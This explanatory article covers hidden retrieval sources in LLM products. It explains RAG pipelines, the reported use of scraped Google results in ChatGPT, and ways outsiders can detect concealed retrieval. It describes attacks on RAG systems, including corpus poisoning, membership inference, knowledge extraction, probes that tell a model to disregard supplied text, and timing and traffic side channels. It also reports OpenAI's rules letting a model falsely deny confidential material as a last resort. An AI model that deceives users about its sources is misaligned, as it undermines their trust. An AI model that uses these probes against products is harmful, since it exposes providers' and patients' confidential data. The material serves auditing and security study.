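# Hidden retrieval sources in LLM products and the confidentiality of knowledge bases

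## How retrieval-backed products work and what they might keep secret

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building products on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Before the model answers a question, software searches an external collection of text, called the knowledge base, and adds relevant passages to the prompt, the text that the model takes as input. The knowledge base might hold a company's manuals, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge it did not acquire in training. Retraining is slow, and it is often impossible because many models are available only through an interface that does not expose their weights. The operator of a knowledge base, however, can change a document in it within hours.

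Some providers tell users how their products use retrieval, and others do not. *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) observes that providers often leave it unclear whether a service uses retrieval at all, and that outsiders have trouble checking. A provider that says nothing could be hiding several different things, which are easy to confuse without some understanding of how retrieval works.

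An imaginary pharmacy chain has an advice assistant on its website. The assistant's knowledge base contains public medicine leaflets, a licensed compendium of drug interactions and the chain's internal guidance for staff. Software has split these into 10,000 passages, and the assistant retrieves five for each customer's question.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks, which are passages short enough to search and to insert in a prompt. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* gives the usual size as 100 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

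Developers set the chunk size themselves. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, the default is 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring chunks. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) ran five open-source RAG pipelines with chunks of about 512 tokens and an overlap of 50. Overlap reduces the damage when a fixed window cuts an argument in half. If the pharmacy's 10,000 chunks average 500 tokens and do not overlap, they total five million tokens.

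An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. The model processes each chunk separately, both in that 2026 paper on embedding spaces and in the ordinary pipeline. An example from OpenAI shows the benefit over keyword search. For a question about when people went to the moon, a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on keyword similarity and 65% on semantic similarity, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% and 28%. Many products run both kinds of search and merge the rankings. Tang and colleagues consider exact matching safer for identifiers and proper names, which matters to a pharmacy whose customers type in brand names.

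When a question arrives, the same model embeds it too. The retriever, the component that picks the chunks most similar to a question, compares the two embeddings, commonly by cosine similarity. Write R(q) for the embedding of a question q and R(p) for that of a chunk p:

sim(q, p) = R(q) · R(p) / (‖R(q)‖ ‖R(p)‖)

The value is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, write the retriever's ranking π of a whole collection P as a sort by this score, from most to least similar:

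π(q) = argsort { sim(q, p) : p ∈ P }

The top-k are the k highest-ranked chunks in π(q), which go into the prompt for one question. In the pharmacy example, P has 10,000 members and k is 5. Because the cut-off is by rank, a question about football still puts five chunks about medicines into the prompt, unless the developer also sets a minimum score. OpenAI set that minimum to zero by default in its Assistants interface.

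An optional query-rewriting step before the search restates the question in a form that retrieves better. In one of OpenAI's examples, a polite request for the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". After the search, an optional reranking step uses a second model to score the candidates more carefully against the question and pass on only the best. Naveed and colleagues allowed their rerankers up to 64 candidates and sent six chunks to the LLM.

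The software then assembles the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a simple prompt, also with k = 5, consisting of a one-line instruction to answer from the context, followed by the chunks in document order and then the question. A commercial product usually adds a system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. At 500 tokens a chunk, the pharmacy's LLM receives about 2,500 tokens of reference text with each question, or 0.05% of the knowledge base. Getting every chunk into a prompt once would take at least 2,000 questions, and in practice many more, because popular chunks are retrieved repeatedly.

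The LLM then writes an answer, which can draw on the chunks, the model's training or both. Naveed and colleagues describe an employee who asks a company chatbot what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the section that defines the term, but the model gives the right answer from its training data anyway. Of their 1,500 test runs, 551 had at least one faulty stage, and 202 of those still ended in a correct answer. So sound advice about ibuprofen from the pharmacy assistant is poor evidence that the pharmacy's documents supplied it.

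In the sequence described so far, every question triggers one search. In agentic retrieval, the LLM's output determines whether a search happens, what the query is, which source is searched and when to stop. OpenAI's *File search*, a hosted search tool, works this way. The pharmacy assistant might answer a greeting without searching and run four searches for a question about a patient on six medicines. A product that uses retrieval may therefore not have used it for a particular answer.

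### What different interfaces reveal

Someone has black-box access to a system if they can send queries and read outputs but can't see its internals. How much they can learn depends on the interface. Garra and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A full-ranking interface returns the passages in order of similarity, as some database search services do. An unordered top-k interface shows which passages the retriever picked, but doesn't reliably show their order. Some RAG products list their sources this way beside the answer. An answer-only interface shows only the generated text.

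One hosting service can offer several of these. AWS's *Retrieving information from data sources using Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* lists an operation that returns the most relevant source chunks, another that returns a written answer with citations to specific chunks, and an agentic operation that splits a complex question into sub-queries and returns the chunks with a trace of the process.

Some arrangements fall between the three categories. OpenAI's file search gives the developer an answer with references to files, but returns the retrieved passages only if the developer requests them. OpenAI's sample response shows the search query and the name of the cited PDF, while the field for search results is empty. A file name can be informative on its own. A customer of the pharmacy would learn something from a citation to a file called "refusing-codeine-sales-2026" even without seeing its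 contents.

All of these are interfaces for developers, who then choose what the public sees. The pharmacy could receive citations from its host and remove them before showing answers to its customers, who would have no way of telling that the citations had existed.

Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Zero means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely words. In an example from Dong (2025), *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a model labelling a lukewarm restaurant review gives "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214, or about 98%, and "Positive" −4.8219, or under 1%. Dong also compared answers written after good retrieval, poor retrieval and no retrieval, and the average log-probability was closest to zero when retrieval was good. Log-probabilities can therefore suggest that a product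 ran a search even when the wording of its answer doesn't show it. Some models don't return them, however. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why newer models had stopped doing so and was told that this was intended behaviour for the 3.X models.

### Five different secrets

A provider with an answer-only product may want to protect any of the following.

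| Secret | What an observer would have to find out | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did the product fetch outside text to write this answer? | Whether the assistant searched anything before it advised on ibuprofen |
| Source | Which collection, publisher, website or file did the text come from? | That the interaction warnings come from one licensed compendium |
| Components | Which models, settings and standing instructions does the product use? | The LLM, the embedding model, the chunk size, k = 5, the system prompt |
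| Membership | Is one particular document in the knowledge base? | Whether last month's recall notice is there |
| Contents | What do the documents say, word for word or in substance? | The staff guidance on when to refuse a sale |

The definition of existence follows Jiang and colleagues, who treat detection as a yes-or-no judgement about a particular response. They point out that a service can have a database without searching it, so a provider's claim to have a medical library does not show whether the library was used for a given answer.

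Knowing that a document is in a collection is easy to confuse with knowing the collection's source or contents. Knowing the source is less specific, since a customer may know that the pharmacy uses a certain compendium but not whether the 2026 supplement is included. In membership inference, the attacker already has the document and tries to find out only whether it is in the collection, whereas in knowledge extraction the attacker lacks the text and tries to recover it through many queries. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and Huang, 2026) also distinguishes membership in the collection that a product searches from membership in a model's training set, the subject of older research. The recall notice could be in the training set but not the collection, or the reverse.

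Many products disclose one of these secrets while keeping another. *DCMI* (2025), a paper on membership inference, assumes a knowledge base whose owner keeps the contents confidential as intellectual property, but notes that many public RAG systems offer introductory descriptions and sample metadata. In those systems, the source is more or less public even though the contents are confidential. Components can be public too. OpenAI published the Assistants interface's default embedding model, chunk size and maximum of 20 chunks per prompt, which reveal none of the text in customers' files.

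The same separation holds when the leak is unwanted. Garra and colleagues identified retrievers from answers alone, without access to the full collection behind them. If someone did this to the pharmacy, they would learn the name of its embedding model but not the staff guidance. Contents can also leak while the existence of their source stays secret. Suppose the assistant paraphrases the guidance on refusing a sale, and the customer takes it for something any chatbot would know. The customer has then learned the substance of an internal document without knowing that the document exists.

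If a user infers from an assistant's answers that a particular document, such as a recall notice, is in its knowledge base, the provider can no longer hide from that user that the knowledge base exists.

### Secret from whom

Whether any of this is secret depends on who is asking. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies adversaries by their access to the model and by what they already know about the data, and the people around the pharmacy differ widely in both.

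Customers have black-box access and usually no prior knowledge of the documents. On a public website, outsiders and competitors have the same access, since anyone can ask a question, but they want different things. A rival chain may care most about the components and the compendium, which would help it build the same product. In an internal tool, these groups have different access, and even two employees may have different rights to the files behind an answer.

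A document's owner, such as the compendium's publisher, already knows what the text says but may not know whether it is in the knowledge base. Membership is then the only one of the five that matters much to the owner.

The people described in the documents also have an interest in secrecy. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, separates private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which parties share on the understanding that it stays between them. A patient's details in a pharmacist's note would be private, while the wholesaler's prices would be confidential. Both count as contents in the table, but the pharmacy owes secrecy to the patient in the first case and to the wholesaler in the second.

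A regulator with the legal power to demand records does not have to guess a product's sources from its outputs. If the product gave harmful advice, the regulator would probably ask for provenance, the record of which documents were used to produce the answer. A company that never logged this would have no such record to provide.

A provider usually hides very little from the companies that host its services. Google deletes the raw files that developers upload to its File Search service after 48 hours, but it stores the imported data until the developer deletes it. The pipelines that Naveed and colleagues studied used models and services from seven providers. A hosted reranker receives the question and the retrieved chunks, and a hosted LLM also receives the system prompt. If the pharmacy rents these services, its customers see only the answers, but it sends other companies a few chunks of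 its staff guidance with each question.

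## Why providers conceal their retrieval sources

Providers rarely explain why they conceal retrieval, so most accounts of their motives come from others. Jiang and colleagues write that companies offer only limited interfaces "to protect proprietary systems and reduce risks". This is plausible, but it is the researchers' own explanation, and they quote no provider to support it. There is firmer evidence for a few motives in rules that OpenAI has published and in lawsuits over search results.

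The best-documented case involves a product that disclosed its use of retrieval but not all of its sources.

### Google results in ChatGPT

In August 2025 the technology news outlet The Information, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that OpenAI had been using scraped Google search results to help produce ChatGPT's answers. Scraping means copying web pages automatically and in bulk. According to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Challenging Google*, one of these people said the data helped with questions about current events, such as news, sports and equity markets. The supplier was SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells Google results to other businesses.

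OpenAI openly said that ChatGPT searches the web. Goodwin noted in *ChatGPT’s answers came from Google Search after all* that the company publicly attributed its search results to its own crawler (software that collects web pages), Microsoft's Bing and licensed publishers, but not to Google.

OpenAI has clear reasons to want Google's data. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Is Using Google Search To Answer Your Questions* reports that Google refused OpenAI's direct request for access to its search index in 2024. The next year, OpenAI's Nick Turley testified in court that the company hoped to serve about 80% of its traffic from its own index, but was "nowhere near close". The Information reported that OpenAI executives also admitted it would be nearly impossible for the company to match Google's accuracy on its own.

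OpenAI's reasons for leaving Google off the list are less clear. It may have been embarrassed to be buying Google's results from a third party while competing with Google. It may also have worried about losing access to those results, because Google had reportedly been trying to block SerpApi for a long time. Both explanations are inferences from OpenAI's position.

SerpApi's website named OpenAI as a customer as late as May 2024. The name was later removed, and reporters could not learn why. Daring Fireball (2025) reproduced the customer list in October 2025, when it had 14 names, including Meta, Nvidia, Perplexity and the United Nations. Apple, which had been on an earlier version, was also missing. A company might be dropped from the list because it stopped buying or because it did not want to be named, and the list doesn't show which.

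A week after the first report, The Information published a profile of SerpApi, whose founder, Julien Khaleghy, would not comment on whether OpenAI was a customer. He said that AI startups brought in about 40% of the company's business, a figure that left out companies with which SerpApi had non-disclosure agreements. If OpenAI has such an agreement, it might explain part of the silence.

The evidence for the arrangement is reasonably good, although OpenAI has not confirmed it. The two sources' account fits SerpApi's old customer list, and an outside developer who planted test pages for ChatGPT to find also concluded that it was drawing on Google. The scale of the arrangement is much less certain. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) cites a study by Ahrefs, a maker of search-marketing software, in which 83.39% of the results ChatGPT chose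 did not appear in Google's results for the same queries. The overlap of about 17% doesn't prove scraping, since two search engines often find the same page. Both figures are compatible with the sources' description of the arrangement as a supplement for current events.

### Copyright claims and confidential contracts

Using an unlicensed supplier may also carry legal risk, and Google's lawsuit against SerpApi gives some idea of its size. Google sued on December 19, 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google accused SerpApi of taking content that Google licenses from others and reselling it for a fee. Google sought between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. At SerpApi's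 volume of queries, the total could have far exceeded its annual revenue of a few million dollars.

Google has lost twice so far in its lawsuit against SerpApi over search scraping. On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all its claims. Google had said that only some of its results pages contained copyrighted material, and she held that the law does not protect access to the rest. She let Google try again over licensed content in Knowledge Panels, the information boxes that accompany some results. SerpApi (2026) called the ruling a win for "all who depend on an open internet". Google amended its complaint in August and lost again in November (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). The judge did not rule that the scraping was lawful, and she gave Google until November 30 to amend the complaint again.

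Customers of scraping companies can also be sued. In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, two other scraping businesses and Perplexity, an AI search company, over Reddit content taken from Google's results. Reddit (2025) alleged that Perplexity was a "willing customer" of at least one of the other defendants. Perplexity was on SerpApi's public customer list at the time. That seems like a good reason to stay off the list, although being on it isn't enough to prompt a lawsuit, since Meta, Nvidia and Samsung were also listed and Reddit did not sue them.

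Providers also have a more general incentive to conceal their sources, because a copyright owner who can't tell which text an answer drew on will struggle to show that the provider used theirs. This probably matters to some providers, but that is again an inference from their interests.

A provider may keep a source secret even when it has licensed the content. PPC Land reported in August 2026 that Google had to rely on three of its own confidential licensing contracts to keep its case against SerpApi alive. One was with Reddit, and Google declined to name its partners in the other two.

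### Protecting the collection and resisting attack

A good knowledge base is expensive to build because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it requires collecting many specialist documents and preparing them for search. A competitor who copies the finished collection avoids much of that cost.

Google's lawsuit against SerpApi is the best-documented example of this worry. Google alleged that SerpApi had undermined its investment in licensed content and made it pay to answer billions of automated queries. Because its search pages were public, Google tried to protect them with SearchGuard, a barrier it launched in January 2025. SearchGuard sends a small test to the browser of an unrecognised visitor. A person's browser passes unnoticed, while large automated systems typically fail. Google said that SearchGuard stopped SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi quickly found ways around it.

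A provider that doubts its safeguards can prevent copying might prefer that fewer people know it has a knowledge base to copy. The pharmacy chain is in this position on a small scale, with its compendium and staff guidance.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, cites "competitive reasons" for hiding their chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models generate before a final answer. Another reason it gives is that this text may contain material that breaks OpenAI's rules for answers. Some providers probably have similar competitive reasons for hiding a valuable knowledge base.

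Jiang and colleagues attribute the concealment partly to security, as a way to "reduce risks". They observe that most published attacks on RAG assume an attacker who already knows that the product uses retrieval, and often which database it searches. In corpus poisoning, for example, an attacker places documents in a knowledge base so that the product retrieves them and changes its answers. Someone who doesn't know that a knowledge base exists has less reason to try this. Measuring how much concealment protects a product in practice requires experiments.

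OpenAI's published security argument is narrower. Some of the company's detailed policies on dangerous information contain dangerous information themselves, so a model that recited them would defeat their purpose. This is a good reason to keep a document's contents confidential, but a weak one for hiding that the document exists.

### Personal data and simple answers

In late 2025, some website owners found what looked like private chatbot messages in Google Search Console, a tool that shows them which searches bring up their pages. The messages seemed to come from people who wanted help with relationships or business problems. Jason Packer, who owns an analytics consultancy, had seen about 200 of them, according to Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?*.

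According to heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, Packer thought that ChatGPT's query-rewriting step had failed to reduce messages to a few search terms, so the software had searched for the whole messages instead.

OpenAI acknowledged a routing glitch that had affected a small number of searches and said it had fixed the problem. TechSpot reported that the company declined to elaborate. Packer welcomed the fix but complained that OpenAI had avoided saying whether it was scraping Google.

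The episode suggests another reason for providers to keep quiet about retrieval. Users who learn that an answer came from an outside search may realise that some version of their question was sent outside too, and they might object if they had shared something private, such as details of their marriage. However, OpenAI's reticence is poor evidence for this motive, because a wish to avoid discussing SerpApi would explain it equally well.

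In many cases, providers probably stay silent about retrieval for the mundane reason that users want an answer without a commentary on how the software produced it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example in which a developer has told the model to use a browsing tool for questions about recent news, and a user asks it to improve the introduction to a message. OpenAI marks it as a mistake for the model to begin by explaining that it won't be browsing, because this would confuse someone who never saw the instruction. The pharmacy might likewise leave file names out of its answers simply because they look untidy on a phone.

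### Silence, refusal and denial

Whatever the provider's motive, leaving retrieval unmentioned is very different from lying about it. If the pharmacy assistant has just used the compendium to answer a question about ibuprofen, it would be lying if it denied using any reference, but not if it simply didn't mention the compendium.

- **Silence:** the answer doesn't mention the compendium.
- **Refusal:** the customer asks whether the assistant looked anything up, and it replies that it can't discuss this.
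- **Denial:** the customer asks the same question, and it replies that it didn't.

Only the last reply is false.

The public record of the SerpApi affair includes both silence and refusal. OpenAI left Google out of its account of its search suppliers, which was silence rather than denial because OpenAI did not claim the list was complete. Still, a partial list can mislead people about as badly as a false one, and OpenAI's gave readers little reason to suspect another supplier. BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places* reports that OpenAI did not confirm or deny the scraping theory after the Search Console leak. That was a refusal, as was Khaleghy's earlier "no comment".

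The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule, which developers and users can't override, that tells the model to keep the text of system prompts and developers' private content confidential by default. The model may usually tell users which tools it has. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't disclose its text, or even its existence, unless company policy allows this. OpenAI's rules are stricter about denying that confidential material exists than about withholding its text or not mentioning it.

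When a user probes for confidential instructions, the model should refuse without confirming or denying anything. In OpenAI's example, a hidden instruction bans the word "delve", and the user asks whether the instructions include that word. OpenAI considers "yes" a leak and "no" a lie, so the model should say that it can't help with that.

The rules also limit what the model may leave unsaid. In another example, the developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI considers it misleading to give the figure in kilometres without comment, so the model should mention that it can't answer in miles. By the same reasoning, if the pharmacy's assistant may search only the chain's own catalogue and a customer asks for the cheapest ibuprofen in town, it should mention that it can't compare prices at other shops. OpenAI makes an exception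 where the instructions are explicitly marked as confidential.

Refusal has a weakness of its own, because it can give the secret away. Imagine that half of all assistants use hidden retrieval and that all of these refuse to discuss it, while only one in ten of the others refuses. The probability that an assistant which refuses is using retrieval is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

Before the refusal it was 50%. It would have stayed at 50% if the assistants with nothing to hide had refused just as often.

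OpenAI acknowledges that with some adversarial prompts even a refusal may reveal confidential information, and that lying may then be the model's only option. It permits lying as a last resort, when strictly necessary to protect information that higher-level instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or when the user is clearly acting in bad faith to extract those instructions. If a developer marks its use of retrieval as confidential, OpenAI's rules could therefore, in rare cases, allow the model to falsely deny using it.

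That exception comes from the 2025 edition, which the company replaced on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition as reorganised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. But he discusses the rules on lying among the parts that are new or important, so the exact terms of the exception may have changed.

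These rules apply to what models write, not to what a company's press office says. A chatbot's false denial that it used search doesn't show that its provider decided to lie. If nothing in the prompt labels the retrieved chunks as search results, the model may have no information about the search and answer incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues warn that a provider might also make false claims that exaggerate what its system can do.

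A developer can make accidental denials less likely by telling the model what it may disclose. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts of their instructions are shareable and which are private. The pharmacy could let its assistant tell customers that it consults reference works without naming the compendium.

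## Can the use of retrieval be hidden?

A provider can hide retrieval from most customers by leaving out the citations. Hiding it from someone who tests for it is harder. In experiments, researchers have used the text of ordinary answers to detect retrieval, with accuracy ranging from chance level to nearly 100%. Someone who can plant a document where the product will retrieve it can get stronger evidence from a single answer.

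### Six tests on ordinary answers

Jiang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments, using a method they call RAG-ID. They built services from six LLMs and three public question sets, each with its own knowledge base of 2.7 to 8.8 million chunks. They also ran every LLM without retrieval, under nearly identical instructions, and the attacker had to tell the two versions apart.

The study covers attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker sees only the text of the LLM's answers and knows the correct answers to the questions. The second knows the LLM and the knowledge base, and also receives log-probabilities. The third knows the LLM and the knowledge base but sees only the answers. The six tests use different signs of retrieval.

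| Test | Sign of retrieval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer is right | On one question set, GPT-4o was right 43.48% of the time without retrieval and 42.54% with it |
| Log-probabilities | A trained classifier recognises the pattern of confidence | The pattern varies between LLMs and even reverses between question sets |
| Perplexity | A different LLM, GPT-2, finds the wording surprising | Accuracy of 50 to 56% on GPT-4o |
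| Comparison | The answer differs from that of an LLM known not to retrieve | The attacker must know or guess the LLM |
| Ignoring the context | The answer changes when the user asks the LLM to disregard supplied text | Accuracy of 50% on Mistral-7B |
| Distracting the retriever | The answer changes when the user adds irrelevant words to the question | Accuracy between 50 and 89% |

Comparing the product's answer with the same LLM's answer to the same question without retrieval worked best by a wide margin. This is probably because the answer without retrieval is a proper control, which shows the attacker what the LLM's training alone produces.

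Comparing answers can reveal retrieval only if retrieved text changes an answer more than the LLM's own randomness does. Jiang and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine similarity between answers. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. Two answers without retrieval had an average similarity of 0.92, and the average fell to 0.53 when one of the two used retrieval.

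Write a for the service's answer, b for the reference LLM's answer to the same question and E for an embedding model. The decision rule is then:

- retrieval, if sim(E(a), E(b)) < λ
- no retrieval, otherwise

To set the threshold λ, the attacker collects answers from services already known to use retrieval and from services known not to. The best λ maximizes the true positive rate (the share of retrieval-based answers that the test flags) minus the false positive rate (the share of other answers that it flags). If λ were 0.8, an answer about ibuprofen with a similarity of 0.6 would count as a sign of retrieval.

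One answer can easily mislead, so the attacker asks ten questions and accepts the majority verdict. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 85% of the time and the vote is tied 10% of the time. In the experiments, asking ten questions instead of one raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, but asking 20 added little more.

A vote helps only if the individual verdicts are usually right. If each of the ten questions detects retrieval 40% of the time, six or more will detect it only 17% of the time. When the researchers chose thresholds for a false positive rate of 20%, the comparison caught every retrieval-based service that used one of the four open-weight LLMs, but only 29% of those that used GPT-4o on HotpotQA. The vote may have lowered the GPT-4o figure in this way.

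### When the attacker knows less

Few outsiders know which LLM and which knowledge base a product uses, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with one or both unknown. If the LLM is unknown, the attacker asks several other LLMs the same question and keeps the highest similarity between the product's answer and any of theirs. If that similarity is below the threshold, the attacker concludes that the product uses retrieval. If the knowledge base is unknown, the attacker asks questions from other collections and uses an average of their thresholds.

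With six LLMs and three knowledge bases, there were 18 combinations in each setting.

| What the attacker knows | Range of accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LLM and knowledge base | Near 100% in most cases | Near 100% |
| LLM only | 85.22 to 99.97% | 98% |
| Knowledge base only | 45.54 to 76.04% | 61% |
| Neither | 55.87 to 99.19% | 81% |

Detecting retrieval without knowing the knowledge base was still more than 95% accurate in 17 of the 18 cases. Not knowing the LLM reduced accuracy much more. On HotpotQA, accuracy was within five percentage points of chance for five of the six LLMs, because two LLMs can answer the same question differently even when neither has looked anything up.

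Strangely, the attacker did better knowing neither than knowing only the knowledge base. For GPT-4o, the three accuracies were 69, 78 and 78% with neither, compared with 46, 58 and 68% with only the knowledge base. Extra knowledge can't really be a handicap, because an attacker can ignore it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the attacker who knew neither benefited from more diverse questions, but the content of the questions may matter more. An attacker who knows the knowledge base asks questions that the knowledge base can answer, and the retrieved passage may support what the LLM would have written anyway. Without that knowledge, the attacker asks questions meant for other collections. The retriever still returns its top-k chunks, which are often irrelevant, and the experimental prompt instructed the LLM to say that it didn't know if the chunks lacked the answer. An LLM without retrieval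 would often have answered the same questions from its training, so its responses would look very different.

If this explanation is right, the test partly detected the instruction to rely on the retrieved text, and retrieval would be harder to detect in a product that lets its LLM fall back on its training. The 61% figure would also overstate the protection gained by concealing the LLM. An attacker who knows that the pharmacy's knowledge base is about medicines could ask about an unrelated subject, such as football.

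### From the experiment to a commercial product

The experimental conditions made the attack easier. Both versions of each service had instructions to answer briefly, and a short wrong answer has little in common with a short right one. Longer, more conversational answers would probably make this difference less clear. The researchers also used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which kept randomness very low and made two answers from the same LLM similar.

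A bigger problem is that commercial products have their own system prompts. Suppose the pharmacy assistant has no knowledge base, but its system prompt tells it to recommend seeing a pharmacist and to avoid naming doses. Its answers would differ from the bare LLM's on almost every medical question, and someone comparing them could mistake the effect of those instructions for retrieval. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the same instructions would affect those answers too.

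The knowledge bases came from Wikipedia and the public web, which LLMs are trained on, and this may have made retrieval harder for the attacker to detect. A passage from a private document would move an answer further from what the LLM would have written without retrieval, so the pharmacy's staff guidance might be easier to detect than an encyclopedia, provided the attacker asked about the right subject.

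All six LLMs date from 2023 and 2024. Jiang and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5, with both the LLM and the knowledge base unknown, and reached 81.32% on HotpotQA, 83.40% on Natural Questions and 73.78% on MS MARCO. So the signal persisted with a stronger model, although one newer LLM is a small sample.

In the main experiments, the software also ran a search for every question. With agentic retrieval it might not, and an answer written without a search contains no trace of retrieval. The researchers partly relaxed this condition by testing FLARE, which searches when the LLM is unsure of what it is about to write. On HotpotQA, with a threshold taken from the ordinary setup, accuracy was 93.75% for GPT-4o and 98.78% for LLaMA-3-8B. That is encouraging for the attacker, but hard trivia questions often make an LLM unsure and so trigger searches. A customer who asks the pharmacy assistant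 what a tablet is may never trigger one.

Minor engineering changes don't seem to offer much protection. Swapping the retriever changed accuracy by less than one point for most LLMs, and varying k between 1 and 10 changed it by about five points at most. Paraphrasing the retrieved chunks before passing them to the LLM changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Jiang and colleagues tried two defences against the log-probability classifier. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence levels by one factor, had almost no effect. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, cut accuracy by more than 20%. Neither defends against the stronger attack, which compares plain answers, and the researchers know of no single defence that removes every difference between the two kinds of answer. A provider can defeat the log-probability test more easily by not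 returning log-probabilities.

### What a positive result is worth

An accuracy of 80% sounds like fairly good evidence, but its value depends on how common hidden retrieval is. Suppose that 30% of services retrieve and that the test errs 20% of the time in each direction. Out of 100 services, 30 retrieve, and the test flags 24 of them. It also flags 14 of the 70 that don't. The probability that a flagged service really uses retrieval is

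0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

More than a third of the accusations would be false. A negative result would be correct more often, about 90% of the time, mainly because most services in this example don't use retrieval.

An attacker choosing targets can tolerate false alarms, since a wrong guess wastes only a few queries. A journalist who wants to accuse the pharmacy of concealing its sources needs a test with far fewer false alarms.

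A second positive result would raise the probability to 87% if it came from an equally accurate test whose errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating the comparison wouldn't meet this condition, because an unusual system prompt could cause the same error both times, so the second test would have to use something other than the wording of the answer.

### Response times, bills and network traffic

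Retrieval takes time. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks, divides the wait for an answer into the time to the first token and the gaps between later tokens:

total wait = time to first token + sum of the gaps between later tokens

Most of the time before the first token is spent queueing and processing the prompt, and longer prompts take longer to process. Retrieval delays the first token because the search takes time and the retrieved text makes the prompt longer. In the pharmacy example, the LLM has to process about 2,500 more tokens before it can start writing.

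Several studies have measured the slowdown in systems the researchers controlled. *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026) tested three LLMs with two styles of prompt on questions about mobile networks. The version without retrieval was fastest in all six cases, even though the timings excluded the search. *SBASH* (2025), a study of decoy servers that imitate a Linux computer, also found that average response times were longer with retrieval for all three LLMs it tested.

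The differences can be small, however. In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), answers took 10.98 seconds on average with seven retrieved chunks and 10.58 seconds with three. In the study of mobile networks, asking LLMs to reason step by step had a far larger effect, making two of them five to ten times slower. An LLM's size doesn't reliably predict its speed either. In *SBASH*, a model with 12 billion parameters was faster than a related one with 4 billion.

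These researchers knew how fast each system was without retrieval. An outsider timing the pharmacy assistant lacks that baseline and could easily mistake a busy server or a long chain of thought for a search. None of the three studies tried to detect hidden retrieval.

Response times can reveal other hidden features of commercial services, such as prompt caching, in which a provider saves its work on a prompt and reuses it to respond faster when the same text arrives again. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) used statistical tests on response times and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. The timings also gave evidence about the undisclosed architecture of OpenAI's embedding model. A similar audit for retrieval seems feasible, particularly for a product that searches on some questions but not on others, because the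 tester could compare its response times across questions.

Bills may also provide evidence for developers who pay by the token. If the pharmacy's host charged for 2,520 input tokens after a customer typed a 20-token question, something must have added the other 2,500. The system prompt could account for some of them, but it would add about the same number to each question.

A bill that gives only a total is much harder to interpret, because many LLMs generate reasoning that users pay for but never see. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that this hidden text often made up more than 90% of the tokens on the bill. A few thousand unexplained tokens could therefore be retrieved chunks or hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating the amount of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. An auditor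 could in principle subtract that estimate from the total and see what remained, but the estimate's error would have to be smaller than the number of retrieved tokens. The pharmacy's ordinary customers couldn't do this, because they don't see a bill.

Someone who watches the network, such as an employer or the operator of a public Wi-Fi connection, may be able to detect retrieval even when the traffic is encrypted. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) recorded the size and timing of data passing between users and LLM agents. Plain conversation produced a fairly even flow, while web searches produced separate bursts for the retrieval and the summary that followed. Academic literature searches produced another recognisable pattern. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a system called AgentPrint that identified which agent had produced the recorded traffic. Its F1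 score was 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications.

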